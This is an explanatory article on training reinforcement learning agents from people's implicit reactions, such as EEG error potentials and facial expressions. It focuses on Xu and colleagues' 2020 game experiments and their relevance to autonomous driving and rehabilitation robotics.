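# Reinforcement learning from human reactions when people cannot give explicit advice, in autonomous driving and rehabilitation robotics

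## Why drivers and patients often cannot advise a learning machine

Reinforcement learning from human reactions trains machines on how people respond to a machine's behaviour, using signals such as a brain response to a mistake, a grimace, a faster pulse, a hand on the steering wheel or a change in gait. Better-known methods of learning from human feedback rely on people to deliberately rate, rank or correct what a machine does. Researchers turned to reactions mainly for settings where such feedback is hard to get, including automated driving and rehabilitation robotics, which covers powered prostheses, assistive arms and exoskeletons (motorised frames worn on the limbs). Most experiments so far have taken place in simulators and laboratories.

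*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes training game-playing programs on the brain signals of people watching them. Its abstract describes continuously giving explicit advice as "not always possible or too restrictive" in autonomous driving and the rehabilitation of disabled people. Its introduction makes a considerably stronger claim, that such feedback is "difficult or even impossible" to obtain there. The evidence on drivers and patients supports the abstract's claim much better.

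### Reward, and how people come into it

In reinforcement learning a machine, usually called the agent, tries actions and learns to choose those that bring more reward over time. Take a car that comes up behind a stalled van on a narrow street. The state is what the car's sensors register: its own speed, the gap to the van, the oncoming traffic. The actions are braking, waiting or steering round. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number for how good that step was. The policy is the learned rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

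$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Someone has to write the reward function, and it is easy to get wrong. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms that driving researchers use into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and repeat a warning from earlier work about a car stuck behind an obstacle. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the designer subtracts 1 for every second the car stands still, to discourage dawdling, and 50 for a collision, which also ends the run. If a stationary van blocks the car for five minutes, the penalty for waiting is 300, or about 95 with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 per second. The penalty for hitting the van is only 50, so a perfectly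 trained policy drives into it.

Any person in the car would object, and developers can use that objection in training in three main ways. The first is to keep the agent's hand-written reward and add a penalty whenever a person signals disapproval. An early system called TAMER used no hand-written reward and learned from button clicks, as in clicker training for animals. The second is to train a reward model, a network that predicts people's judgments. People compare pairs of recorded drives, the network learns to score the preferred drives higher, and the agent then practises against the network without further human input. The third is to collect corrected actions. In DAgger, a standard algorithm of this type, the agent drives, an expert gives the action they would have taken in each state the agent visited, and the agent trains on those actions before driving again.

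All three need a step that is easy to overlook. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a translation from a raw measurement $m$ to a pair:

$$\phi: m \to (\mathcal{T}, r_{fb})$$

Here $r_{fb}$ is the value of the feedback and $\mathcal{T}$ is its target, the piece of behaviour it concerns. The value of a button marked "bad" needs no interpretation, but for a frown or a brain signal, $\phi$ has to be a statistical model, which makes errors. The target can be uncertain in either case, because a press that arrives a second late may be matched to the wrong action.

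### What advice asks of a person

Explicit advice is feedback that a person gives on purpose to teach the machine, such as a button press, a rating or a spoken correction. To give it, a person must be watching, must answer before the moment has passed, and must be physically able to answer, for example by hand or voice. Their advice must also be correct, and they must keep giving it for as long as the machine is training.

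Drivers often have too little time to give advice. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long people need to take back control from an automated car, measured from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking input. The average across 520 cases was 2.72 seconds, and study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 cases, gave a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds. The distributions have long right tails, so a fair number of drivers take far longer than the mean. Regaining control is more work than pressing a button, so these figures are only a rough guide to how fast a driver could rate an action. Still, at 50 km/h a car covers about 38 metres in 2.72 seconds, and many of the actions worth rating are over by then.

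Drivers' hands and eyes are also busy. Shen, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Touchscreens in Motion*, had 16 people drive a simulated city route while tapping targets on a tablet beside the wheel. Their tapping throughput, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, was 58.1% lower than that of a small group who tapped without driving. Their drift from the road's centreline grew by 41.9% once they began tapping. The US road safety agency NHTSA advises against glances away from the road of more than two seconds. A thumb button on the wheel would surely distract drivers less than a tablet, but it would still distract them. Speaking frees the hands but still takes attention. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, points out that a useful question to the driver can use up attention that the manoeuvre needs. The answer may also be hard to interpret, because a driver who glances up and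 says "I'm ready" may have understood the road ahead or may just be going along with the request.

A reinforcement learning system learns which actions are bad partly by taking them, and on the road a bad action can cause an accident. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment in which 32 people supervised a car that steered itself until the system reached its limits in a bend. All of them entered the oncoming lane. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, partly because they had to return their hands to the wheel. Supervisors who cannot reliably prevent an accident probably cannot advise the system as it happens either.

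DAgger has several of these problems. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) note in *Expert Intervention Learning* that the expert must label every state the agent visits, including states no competent driver would reach, and that this is mentally demanding and can be unsafe. The expert's suggestions also don't affect the car while it moves. People who turn a wheel and feel no response tend to respond late and then overcorrect, which makes the labels worse.

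Passengers have free hands and can look wherever they like, but they mostly know about comfort, which is hard to quantify. According to a review by Abouelazm and colleagues, there is no established comfort standard that a reward for automated driving could use; the prevailing industry standard measures vibration at the passenger's spine. Several of the reward functions in the review leave comfort out. Asking passengers does not scale, because they change from trip to trip and some trips have none.

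For patients, the first obstacle is often communication, and some lose several ways of communicating at once. Hybbinette, Schalling and colleagues (2021), in *Recovery of Apraxia of Speech and Aphasia*, examined 70 people with a weakened or paralysed arm about four weeks after a first stroke. Half had damage in the left hemisphere. Of those 35, 25 (71%) had aphasia, a language impairment that can affect understanding as well as speaking, and 20 (57%) also had apraxia of speech, a difficulty in planning speech movements. In the group with both, the median score on a standard test of arm movement was 2 out of 60. Such a patient cannot press a button with the affected hand, cannot say "too fast", and may not understand a question. Brady (2021), in *Predictors of Poststroke Aphasia Recovery*, estimates that about a third of the world's 25.7 million stroke survivors have aphasia.

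The experiment in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022) required both stamina and judgment. Ten able-bodied young adults walked on a treadmill in powered ankle exoskeletons. The assistance changed every two minutes, and the wearers signalled with a thumb up or down whether the new setting felt more tiring than the last. Most gave about 100 answers, which took roughly eleven 20-minute blocks of walking over three or four days. An agent that acts every 1.5 seconds, like those of Xu and colleagues, would use 100 labels in two and a half minutes. Few patients in gait therapy could walk for nearly four hours to supply that many.

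The wearers' answers were not very accurate either. On average, their metabolic rate, the energy their bodies used, had to change by 22.7% before they could tell the direction of the change three times out of four. This threshold varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The best exoskeletons save about 14%, so a typical wearer asked whether a real improvement had reduced their energy use would answer only somewhat better than chance. Medrano and colleagues note that comfort, stability and preference are even harder to quantify. Yet the body seems to register something that the person cannot report. The paper cites earlier experiments in which people walked with the step width that used the least energy, and in which exoskeleton wearers shifted towards gaits that used less energy when the device penalised their usual one. This is perhaps the best argument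 for reading reactions, because they sometimes hold information that advice would lack, even from a person perfectly able to give it.

### Testing button presses on an online crowd

Xu and colleagues also measured how explicit advice gets worse under time pressure. They recruited anonymous workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them an agent moving through a maze. They asked the workers to press one key when the agent made a correct move and another when it made a wrong one. The agent moved every 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds, and 80% of its moves were correct. Each speed had three trials, and the speeds came in random order. The researchers collected 281 responses, but the number of workers may be smaller because one worker could respond at all three speeds.

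Many workers had labelled hardly anything, so the researchers dropped those who had responded to fewer than half of the moves. This removed 22 workers at the slowest speed, 28 at the middle speed and 44 at the fastest. The table gives the results with and without them.

| Time per move | Responses | Correct moves marked correct (all → after removal) | Wrong moves caught (all → after removal) | Average delay on wrong moves, after removal | Comfort, 1 to 7 |
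|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 87 | 56.6% → 74.1% | 41.5% → 53.4% | 539 ms | 5.4 |
| 1.0 s | 91 | 49.8% → 69.8% | 38.8% → 52.6% | 451 ms | 4.9 |
| 0.5 s | 103 | 34.9% → 56.4% | 14.1% → 21.6% | 203 ms | 3.9 |

Even the attentive workers caught only about half of the mistakes when they had 1.5 seconds per move, and about a fifth when they had half a second. Most participants said they would want 1.5 to 3 seconds or more to label every move correctly.

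The catch rate barely changes between 1.5 and 1.0 seconds per move (53.4% to 52.6%), then drops sharply. Reaction delays may explain the drop. At the slowest speed, workers pressed an average of 539 milliseconds after a wrong move. When moves come every 500 milliseconds, a press that late would come after the next move has appeared and would probably count as a label for that one. If so, the 203-millisecond average at the top speed is partly an artefact, because it mixes quick presses with late ones credited to the wrong move. The paper does not test this explanation, but it fits the numbers. It is the target problem again, since many of the workers may well have seen the mistake but labelled the wrong move.

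The workers' labels seem better than Xu and colleagues suggest when they call the best catch rate, 53.4%, only marginally better than random labelling. Someone pressing keys at random would catch half of the wrong moves but also mark half of the correct ones as wrong, whereas these workers marked 74.1% of the correct moves as correct. Missing answers also appear to count against the workers, since both rates rise when the least responsive workers are removed. The removal step has a weakness too, because a worker who answered less than half the time may have been unable to keep up rather than not trying. At the fastest speed, this step removed 43% of the workers.

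The experiment provides fair evidence that key presses stop working as step-by-step labels when steps come every half second, but it does not give a rate for drivers. The workers were unsupervised, faced no risk and had an incentive to finish quickly, whereas a driver whose car drifts towards a lorry has a strong reason to notice. In other respects, the workers had an easier task than a driver. They had both hands free and nothing to steer, and the right move in a maze is usually obvious, while the right move when merging into traffic often is not. The experiment provides almost no evidence about patients, because taking part required a working hand and an understanding of the instructions. The researchers also compare the key presses with brain signals, but the comparison is not clean because the brain recordings came from five volunteers watching in a laboratory.

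### Reactions, and which of them count

A reaction, or implicit feedback, is something a person does or undergoes without meaning to teach the machine, but which the machine uses as feedback. Researchers have tried involuntary or nearly involuntary reactions, such as brain responses to errors, facial expressions and pulse. They have also tried deliberate acts that serve another purpose. For example, a driver may brake to keep a safe distance, and the machine can treat the braking as negative feedback on its driving. Rehabilitation adds measurements of how the body responds to wearing a device, such as gait symmetry, muscle effort or the energy used in walking.

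Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a person notices an error, whether their own or a machine's, the recording tends to show a brief, characteristic pattern called the error-related potential (ErrP). In *Evaluating robotic actions*, Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues (2025) summarise the pattern usually seen when people watch someone or something else make an error. A negative deflection over the front and centre of the head peaks 250 to 270 milliseconds after the error, sometimes followed by a positive one at 350 to 450 milliseconds, and many studies find another negative one at 400 to 550 milliseconds. The positive deflection tends to be missing when the error has no consequence for the observer. Errors that people see, hear or feel by touch can all produce ErrPs, which makes them attractive as a general alarm. The pattern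 is hard to spot in a single noisy recording, so a trained classifier, called a decoder, has to label each stretch of signal as "error" or "no error". Its sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct actions it leaves unflagged. The later peaks come hardly sooner than the crowd's key presses at 539 milliseconds. The main advantage of using ErrPs is that people don't need a working hand to press a key, though they still have to watch the machine. Xu and colleagues concede that collecting a brain response to every step would be extremely inconvenient for the user, even though the user doesn't have to do anything.

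Researchers disagree about whether "implicit" feedback can include deliberate acts. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, values ErrPs because they arise automatically and involuntarily, and much of the brain-signal work shares that narrow view. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) reserves the term for signals that people naturally give off in social interaction, such as facial expressions and tone of voice, and notes that other researchers have used it for whatever feedback is implied when a person gives none explicitly. Metz and colleagues use the term more broadly. For them implicit feedback need not be unconscious, and it includes even ordinary speech, because a machine has to interpret a sentence before it can use it. They would therefore count a spoken correction as implicit feedback,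 although it is explicit advice by the definition above.

Driving research often defines implicit feedback broadly. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio et al., 2026) applies the term to moments when a driver voluntarily presses a pedal or changes the set speed because they dislike how the automation is driving. *Expert Intervention Learning* separates a single intervention into explicit and implicit feedback. The expert's steering is explicit because it demonstrates what to do. The moment the expert steps in is implicit, as is all the time they let the car carry on, which the algorithm treats as "good enough".

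The review *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) traces the terms "implicit" and "explicit" feedback to information retrieval, the study of search systems, where feedback was implicit if people gave it while pursuing their own task and not to help the system. By that definition, a commuter who grabs the wheel to avoid a cyclist is reacting, even if the movement is deliberate, while a safety driver who makes the same movement to train the car is giving advice. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a driving policy on data of this kind, logs of human takeovers. Sensors cannot record a driver's purpose, so the same entry in such a log can be either a reaction or advice.

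The choice of definition has practical consequences for patients. An intervention needs hands, attention and quick judgment, much as a button press does, so interventions are of little use to somebody who cannot move. The absence of an intervention can also be misinterpreted. Metz and colleagues note that when people offer feedback on their own initiative, a system may treat the absence of feedback as agreement. That is reasonable for an alert driver with a foot near the brake, but not for a driver absorbed in a film or a patient strapped into an orthosis who has no means of objecting.

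People can give explicit advice more often than the stronger version of the premise suggests. In the stroke sample of Hybbinette and colleagues, ten of the 35 people with left-sided damage had neither aphasia nor apraxia of speech, and none of the 35 with right-sided damage had either. So 45 of the 70 had an impaired arm but neither of these barriers to saying what they thought of a robot. The study left out people who could not follow even adapted instructions, so the true share is probably lower. A stroke that weakens one arm often leaves the other hand able to press a button. The treadmill walkers managed a thumb signal every two minutes, and exoskeleton researchers have built tuning methods that rely on wearers comparing one setting with another. Feng observes that a passenger in a driverless taxi can state preferences without having to take the wheel.

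Many drivers and patients can give explicit advice, but not continuously, so it comes rarely and late. For example, a driver who cannot rate a lane change while it happens can rate a twenty-minute trip when it ends. But that one rating covers all the braking, merging and waiting, and does not directly show which of those actions the driver was judging. For people with no reliable movement or speech, reactions may be the only feedback available.

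## Brain responses to errors as rewards for game-playing agents

Xu and colleagues at Georgia Tech had driving and rehabilitation in mind, but they tested their idea on three small computer games, with people who only watched. They posted an early draft, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, in June 2020 and later published the paper in *Neurocomputing*.

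### The brain's response to a mistake

Researchers using implanted electrodes reported signs of an error-processing system in the brain as early as the 1960s, but most of the work dates from the 1990s, according to a review by Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*. In the classic experiments, people responded to a stimulus as fast as possible and sometimes pressed the wrong key. Some 50 to 200 milliseconds after a wrong press, electrodes over the front and centre of the head picked up a negative deflection, the error-related negativity. A positive deflection usually followed at 200 to 500 milliseconds. This positive deflection seems to accompany awareness of the error and is absent in some error trials. A negativity similar to the first appears about 250 milliseconds after a person learns from feedback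 that they made an error. Both negative deflections probably originate in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

In 2004, van Schie and colleagues recorded a comparable response in people watching someone else make a mistake. It peaked 252 milliseconds after the mistake. The discovery was important for training machines because a person watching an agent play produces this same kind of response, called an "observation error." Most brain-machine experiments use it because it is easy to set up.

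Error-related potentials vary more than their shared name suggests. The review distinguishes seven kinds, according to who made the error and how the person found out about it. It tried to establish which peaks to expect for each kind but could not, because even very similar tasks produced different peaks at different times. Researchers therefore usually train a new decoder for each person, and often for each task.

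It is also unclear how much of the signal is specific to errors. A negativity at 200 to 300 milliseconds also follows conflicting stimuli, and some researchers think the later positivity is related to the P300, a response to rare events. A decoder might therefore be partly detecting surprise. That would be a problem for reinforcement learning, because an untrained agent makes so many mistakes that they soon stop being surprising. The evidence is mixed. Chavarriaga and Millán found weaker peaks when 40% of a cursor's moves were wrong than when 20% were. Pezzetta and colleagues still found error potentials at an error rate of 80%, but they did not report how well a decoder could detect them. Most researchers calibrate their decoders at error rates of 20 to 30%, much lower than an untrained agent's.

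### Three games and a silent observer

Xu and colleagues built their games so that anybody watching could tell at once whether a move was right. In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right along a row of 20 squares towards a target at most three squares away. In Catch, an egg falls one row at a time through a 10-by-10 grid while the agent moves a basket left or right or keeps it still. In Maze, the agent moves in four directions through a fixed 10-by-10 maze towards a target. If it walks into a wall, it blinks to show the observer that it tried to move.

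The agent acted every 1.5 seconds while the observer sat still and watched. The paper describes five participants, although one of its tables lists twelve. Agarwal, one of the two lead authors, gives a fuller count in a later PhD thesis: 12 people watched Maze, 8 watched Catch and 6 watched Wobble. Six people watched all three, and their average age was 26.8. Each wore a cap with 16 gel-filled electrodes, which recorded 125 samples per second. A session with one game lasted less than 15 minutes, and the Maze sessions yielded about 7,500 moves, or roughly 625 per person.

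Maze best shows how this feedback might help an agent. The game gives only one reward, for the result at the end. If an agent loses after forty moves, that reward doesn't directly show which of them were bad, but an observer can see at each junction whether the move was bad.

### From scalp voltages to a label

The decoder first applies a band-pass filter, which keeps a middle range of frequencies. This removes slow drifts, for instance from sweat under an electrode, and fast noise from muscles and mains electricity. Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) point out in *ERP-XTTN*, a benchmark of decoders, that some filters use samples from after the moment being filtered. Such filters work on a finished recording but cannot run live.

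The program then extracts the 800 milliseconds of signal that follow each move. At 125 samples per second, that gives 100 samples from each of 16 electrodes, or 1,600 numbers per move. Each person provides only a few hundred moves to learn from, so a classifier trained directly on all 1,600 numbers would probably fit noise.

A spatial filter called xDAWN reduces them. Each electrode picks up a mixture of many brain sources, and a weighted sum of electrodes can bring out one source and suppress others. xDAWN looks for the weights $w$ that make the average error response stand out most from the whole recording:

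$$w^* = \arg\max_w \frac{w^\top A A^\top w}{w^\top X X^\top w}$$

Here $A$ is the average response to wrong moves, and $X$ is the entire signal, including noise. Both have one row per electrode. The best few sets of weights combine the signals from the 16 electrodes into a few cleaner ones.

Next, the decoder summarises each move in a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of signals rises and falls together. Covariance ignores the order of events, so the timing of the peaks would be lost. The usual remedy is to stack the average error response on top of the recorded signals before computing the table. Some entries then measure how closely the signals from that move follow the average error response.

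Covariance matrices have an awkward geometry. They form a curved space, and ordinary straight-line distances between them can mislead, much as a ruler laid across a world map gives wrong distances between continents. The decoder therefore projects each matrix $C$ onto a flat space that touches the curved one at the average matrix $M$:

$$S = \log\left(M^{-1/2}\, C\, M^{-1/2}\right)$$

The logarithm is a matrix logarithm. If a trial's matrix equals the average, $S$ is zero, and the entries of $S$ grow as the trial departs from the average. A regression treats these entries as an ordinary list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results into one score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the decoder flags the move as an error. Lowering the threshold catches more real errors but also raises more false alarms.

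### How often the decoder was right

Xu and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a decoder gives a randomly chosen wrong move a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. The AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold lies. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect decoder gives 1. Their decoders reached 0.89, 0.83 and 0.77 in the three games when trained and tested on the same game.

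Agarwal reports that, with a threshold set, the decoder caught 77.0% of wrong moves and left 83.6% of right moves unflagged. Both figures are higher than those for the online workers who gave feedback by pressing keys, though laboratory volunteers and anonymous workers are hardly comparable. Accuracy also varied more for wrong moves than for right ones, which is a drawback because the agent most needs feedback on wrong moves.

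The most valuable result may be the transfer between games. A decoder trained on people watching Catch scored an AUC of 0.81 on Maze without retraining, which is within the range of decoders trained and tested on the same game. This matters because researchers need to know which moves were wrong to train a decoder, and if they know that, they can compute the reward without an observer. With transfer, they can calibrate the decoder on a toy task with known answers and use it on a task without them. Transfer also saves time, as Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues put typical calibration at 20 to 30 minutes.

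Catch and Maze are similar, though, each with a small grid and a clear move every 1.5 seconds. Other groups have had mixed results with transfer. The review describes an early experiment with two people in which detection got worse when the observers could choose the target, and a later one with twelve people in which new targets made no significant difference. Error potentials can also peak at different times in different tasks, so a decoder that has learned their timing in one task may miss them in another.

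The design of the 2020 decoder still works well on new people. Wyman and Hirshfield tested five methods on people whose recordings the methods had never seen, using only three electrodes and a filter that could run live. xDAWN with covariance matrices scored 0.837 and 0.785 on two public datasets of error potentials, and EEGNet, a compact neural network, scored 0.858 and 0.792. Scores varied much more between people than between these two methods, with standard deviations of around 0.1, so the choice of observer probably matters more than the choice of algorithm.

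Adding sensory feedback may improve error decoding more than better algorithms do. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had twelve people watch an agent in a maze. Their best decoder was 81.7% accurate with visual feedback alone and 91.2% accurate when a tone and a vibration also signalled whether the move was right. When both extra cues contradicted the picture, accuracy was 86.5%. Participants pressed a button when they saw an error, and the researchers aligned the error trials to the button press but the correct trials to the agent's arrival at a junction. They acknowledge that the decoder may therefore have partly learned to recognise the hand movement. A paralysed patient would not make that movement. A machine would also need to detect its own errors to give accurate cues, and the decoder is meant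 to provide that information.

### Penalising every flagged move

The simplest way to use the decoder is to subtract something from the reward whenever it flags a move:

$$r'_t = r_t - c\,\hat{e}_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the game's own reward, $\hat{e}_t$ is 1 if the decoder flags the move and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the agent in Maze reaches a junction where it should turn right to reach the target, but it turns left. The game gives no reward for this move because the episode isn't over. The observer notices the mistake, and the decoder's score passes the threshold. With $c = 1$, the agent then receives −1 instead of 0, so it can learn that turning left was a mistake before the game ends.

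Xu and colleagues call this "full access" because it needs a brain response to every move throughout training. It took about 2,070 labels per person. At 1.5 seconds per move, a person would have to watch a maze for 52 minutes without a break to produce that many, and a 15-minute session yields at most 600. The recordings Agarwal lists come to less than a third of the number needed. The labels therefore can't all have come from one short session with a live observer, and the results are better evidence of what a decoder of this quality could do for an agent than of what a person would tolerate.

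### Modelling the observer's judgment in advance

Their second method requires much less of the observer, who watches only 10 or 20 trajectories (complete runs of the game) before training begins. The decoder labels each move, and a model learns from these labels to predict the observer's judgment. The agent then trains against the model without the observer.

The model is a soft-Q function. It gives each action $a$ in each state $s$ a score $Q(s,a)$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

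$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \pi_Q(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha}$$

$V(s)$ is there to make the probabilities add up to 1. The "temperature" $\alpha$ sets how decisive the model is: with a small $\alpha$ nearly all the probability goes to the action with the highest score, and with a large one the actions come out almost equal. Fitting the model means choosing the scores so that unflagged moves become probable and flagged moves improbable, by maximising

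$$J(Q) = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D^+} \log \pi_Q(a \mid s) + \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D^-} \log\bigl(1 - \pi_Q(a \mid s)\bigr)$$

where $D^+$ holds the unflagged moves and $D^-$ the flagged ones.

In a made-up example at the same junction, $\alpha = 1$ and the scores after fitting are 2 for "right" and 0 for the other three directions. Then $V(s) = \log(e^2 + 3) \approx 2.34$, so the model gives "right" a probability of 71% and "left" just under 10%.

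A score says how good a move is in view of everything that may follow it, whereas the agent needs a reward for a single step. The usual relation between the two is that a move's score equals its immediate reward plus the discounted score of the best move in the next state $s'$. Turning this round gives the auxiliary reward:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - t(s) - \gamma \max_{a'}\bigl[Q(s',a') - t(s')\bigr]$$

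The term $t(s)$ is a baseline for each state. It is needed because the labels only compare moves within the same state, so the fit could add 10 to all four scores in some square without changing any probability or $J(Q)$. Without a baseline, and with $\gamma = 0.9$, a correct step into that square would then receive a reward of $2 - 0.9 \times 12 = -8.8$ instead of about 0.2. The next step out of the square would offset the difference, so the best policy wouldn't change, but such large swings in reward make learning slow and erratic. The researchers remove these swings by fitting the baseline so that the auxiliary rewards on the recorded trajectories stay small.

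Back at the junction, let the baseline be 1.5 both there and in the next square, and let the best score in the next square be 2. Going left earns $(0 - 1.5) - 0.9 \times (2 - 1.5) = -1.95$. Going right, into a square with the same values, earns $(2 - 1.5) - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The agent adds this to the game's reward with a weight that shrinks as training goes on:

$$r' = r + \beta(n)\,\hat{r}, \qquad \beta(n) = 3e^{-n/80}$$

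where $n$ is the number of the episode. The weight starts at 3, so the wrong turn first costs 5.85. By episode 80 it costs 2.15, by episode 240 it costs 0.29, and by episode 400 only 0.04. From then on the agent plays almost entirely for the game's own reward.

Xu and colleagues report that agents learned 2.25 times faster with feedback from error potentials than without it, and that the second method needed 75.56% fewer queries to the observer than full access. The same reduction would cut the 2,070 labels to about 500, or some 13 minutes of watching. The reduction in queries is the more practical result because a person could provide the feedback in one sitting.

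The factor of 2.25 depends on the baseline, an agent that received no human feedback and only a very sparse reward. A designer could have written a better reward for a maze, for example by rewarding each step closer to the target along the shortest path. The review describes a similar study by Akinola and colleagues, also from 2020, that did include a richer hand-written reward. Guidance learned from brain signals performed about as well as the richer reward and clearly better than the sparse one. So observers may be most useful where nobody knows how to write a good reward.

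### Learning from labels that are often wrong

Reinforcement learning can use a decoder that misses nearly a quarter of the wrong moves, because it tolerates noisy rewards provided that they are right more often than not. If five observers' responses to the same wrong turn each have a 77% chance of being decoded as "error", and the decoder's mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. The soft-Q model does something like this averaging when a move appears several times in the recorded trajectories. Averaging cannot correct mistakes that repeat, such as when an observer misjudges the same corner every time. The fading weight gives some protection even then, because the game's reward eventually outweighs the decoded one.

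Other groups have also found that agents can learn from inaccurate decoders. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, Schiatti's group simulated decoders that were right 100%, 80% and 60% of the time on a grid task, and even the 60% decoder cut the agent's first route to the target from 80 steps to 20. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports faster learning for a robot arm even with participants whose signals the decoder read only moderately well. Better decoders still train better agents, and nearly all the studies in the review that checked for this correlation found it.

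Agents can tolerate only so much decoder error. Akinola's group reported live results for only five of seven participants, because the decoder was too inaccurate for the other two. Luo and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model on the error potentials of twelve people and used it in four harder simulations, including a running cheetah and a four-legged "ant". Their decoder was right 70% of the time, and the agents ended up with lower rewards than agents that learned from explicit human answers. This is perhaps the most worrying precedent for moving beyond grids, and the decoder was only a little worse than the one at Georgia Tech.

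The small size of the games helps. Maze has at most 100 squares and four directions, so 500 labels could in principle cover each of its 400 or fewer combinations of state and action once. A car almost never encounters the same situation twice, so a reward model for driving would have to generalise from the few moments an observer happened to see. The Georgia Tech experiments provide little evidence of how well a model built on noisy brain signals would do that.

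### Before and after 2020

Chavarriaga and colleagues had already used error potentials to teach a machine in 2007, with three people who watched a cursor step towards a target or away from it. Their decoder was right 76% of the time, and in a later analysis of the recordings a learning rule found the correct policy within about 40 trials. In 2013 Iturrate and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid. They computed the best route to every possible target beforehand, and used the brain signals only to work out which target the person had in mind. The cursor reached the target in 21 to 25 steps, compared with 150 for a random walk. This method works well even with a bad decoder, but only when somebody can list all the possible goals in advance.

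The review covers this line of work but not the paper by Xu and colleagues. Compared with the work it covers, their contribution seems to be combining a decoder that transfers between games with a way to collect the labels before training, so that the human is not needed afterwards. Akinola's group limited the human's involvement in a similar way. They trained a network to predict the decoder's labels, used it to guide the agent's early exploration, and switched it off once the agent could learn from the sparse reward alone.

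Later researchers have mostly tried to address the weaknesses of earlier work. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) objects to treating the signal as a yes-or-no trigger. This objection also applies to Xu and colleagues, whose threshold gives the same label to scores just above it and far above it. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) tries to avoid live recordings by predicting the brain's response from images of the road. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) replaces EEG with a light-based measure of blood flow in the brain, and uses it both to adjust the agent's reward and to decide which past experiences the agent should revisit.

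### From grid games to roads and clinics

The Georgia Tech study included no drivers or patients. Agarwal defends the games as stand-ins for real environments because researchers can control and repeat them exactly. That is a good reason to begin with games, but it doesn't show that the results apply to driving or rehabilitation. The experiments support only the claim that healthy young adults who watch a simple game attentively produce brain signals good enough to speed up an agent's learning. They didn't test whether drivers and patients can give explicit advice.

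The claim looks more promising for patients than for drivers. Someone who can't move or speak may still be able to watch a robotic arm, and may have good reason to watch it closely. The review mentions a decoder trained on healthy people that also worked for people with spinal cord injuries, though less accurately. A driver looking at a phone won't respond to a mistake they haven't seen. Even an attentive driver responds only after the mistake has happened, which is late for preventing an accident but could still help with training.

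Timing may be the hardest problem. In the games, each move appears at a known moment, and the decoder analyses the 800 milliseconds of brain signal that follow. Traffic isn't divided into moves like this. When a car drifts slowly towards the kerb, the error has no clear start, and different passengers will notice it at different moments. Omedes and colleagues studied this with a cursor that strayed from its path either suddenly or gradually. They found no recognisable pattern in the averaged brain signals for gradual errors, but a detector trained on sudden errors and run continuously over the recording could detect gradual ones too.

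## Facial expressions of people watching a machine learn

A camera is easier to tolerate than an electrode cap, but facial expressions are less regularly timed than brain signals. A frown may come several seconds after a mistake, shortly before it, or not at all. To train a machine on facial expressions, researchers therefore have to work out what an expression means and which action it refers to.

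### Learning what expressions mean

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and the engineering company Bosch, is probably the most careful work on what these expressions mean. Several earlier groups asked people to teach with their faces and decided in advance what the expressions meant, counting a smile as praise, for example. Cui and colleagues told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research, then used a neural network to learn what the reactions meant.

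The framework has two stages. In the first, people watch an agent do a task whose rewards the researchers know, and a network learns to predict those rewards, or a related quantity, from recordings of the viewers. In the second, people watch an agent whose rewards are unknown or rare, and the network's predictions substitute for the missing rewards. The network receives only the viewers' face and head movements, not the state of the game, so in principle it can be used for other tasks.

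The first stage only works if viewers want what the reward function measures, so the researchers tied the viewers' pay to it. In a game called Robotaxi, a small bus drove round an 8-by-8 grid. Each viewer started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease the bus for each of three rounds. The bus earned $6 for every passenger it picked up, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers deliberately made it drive badly. After each pickup or collision, it headed at random for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and it occasionally switched target on the way. The 17 viewers were mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20.

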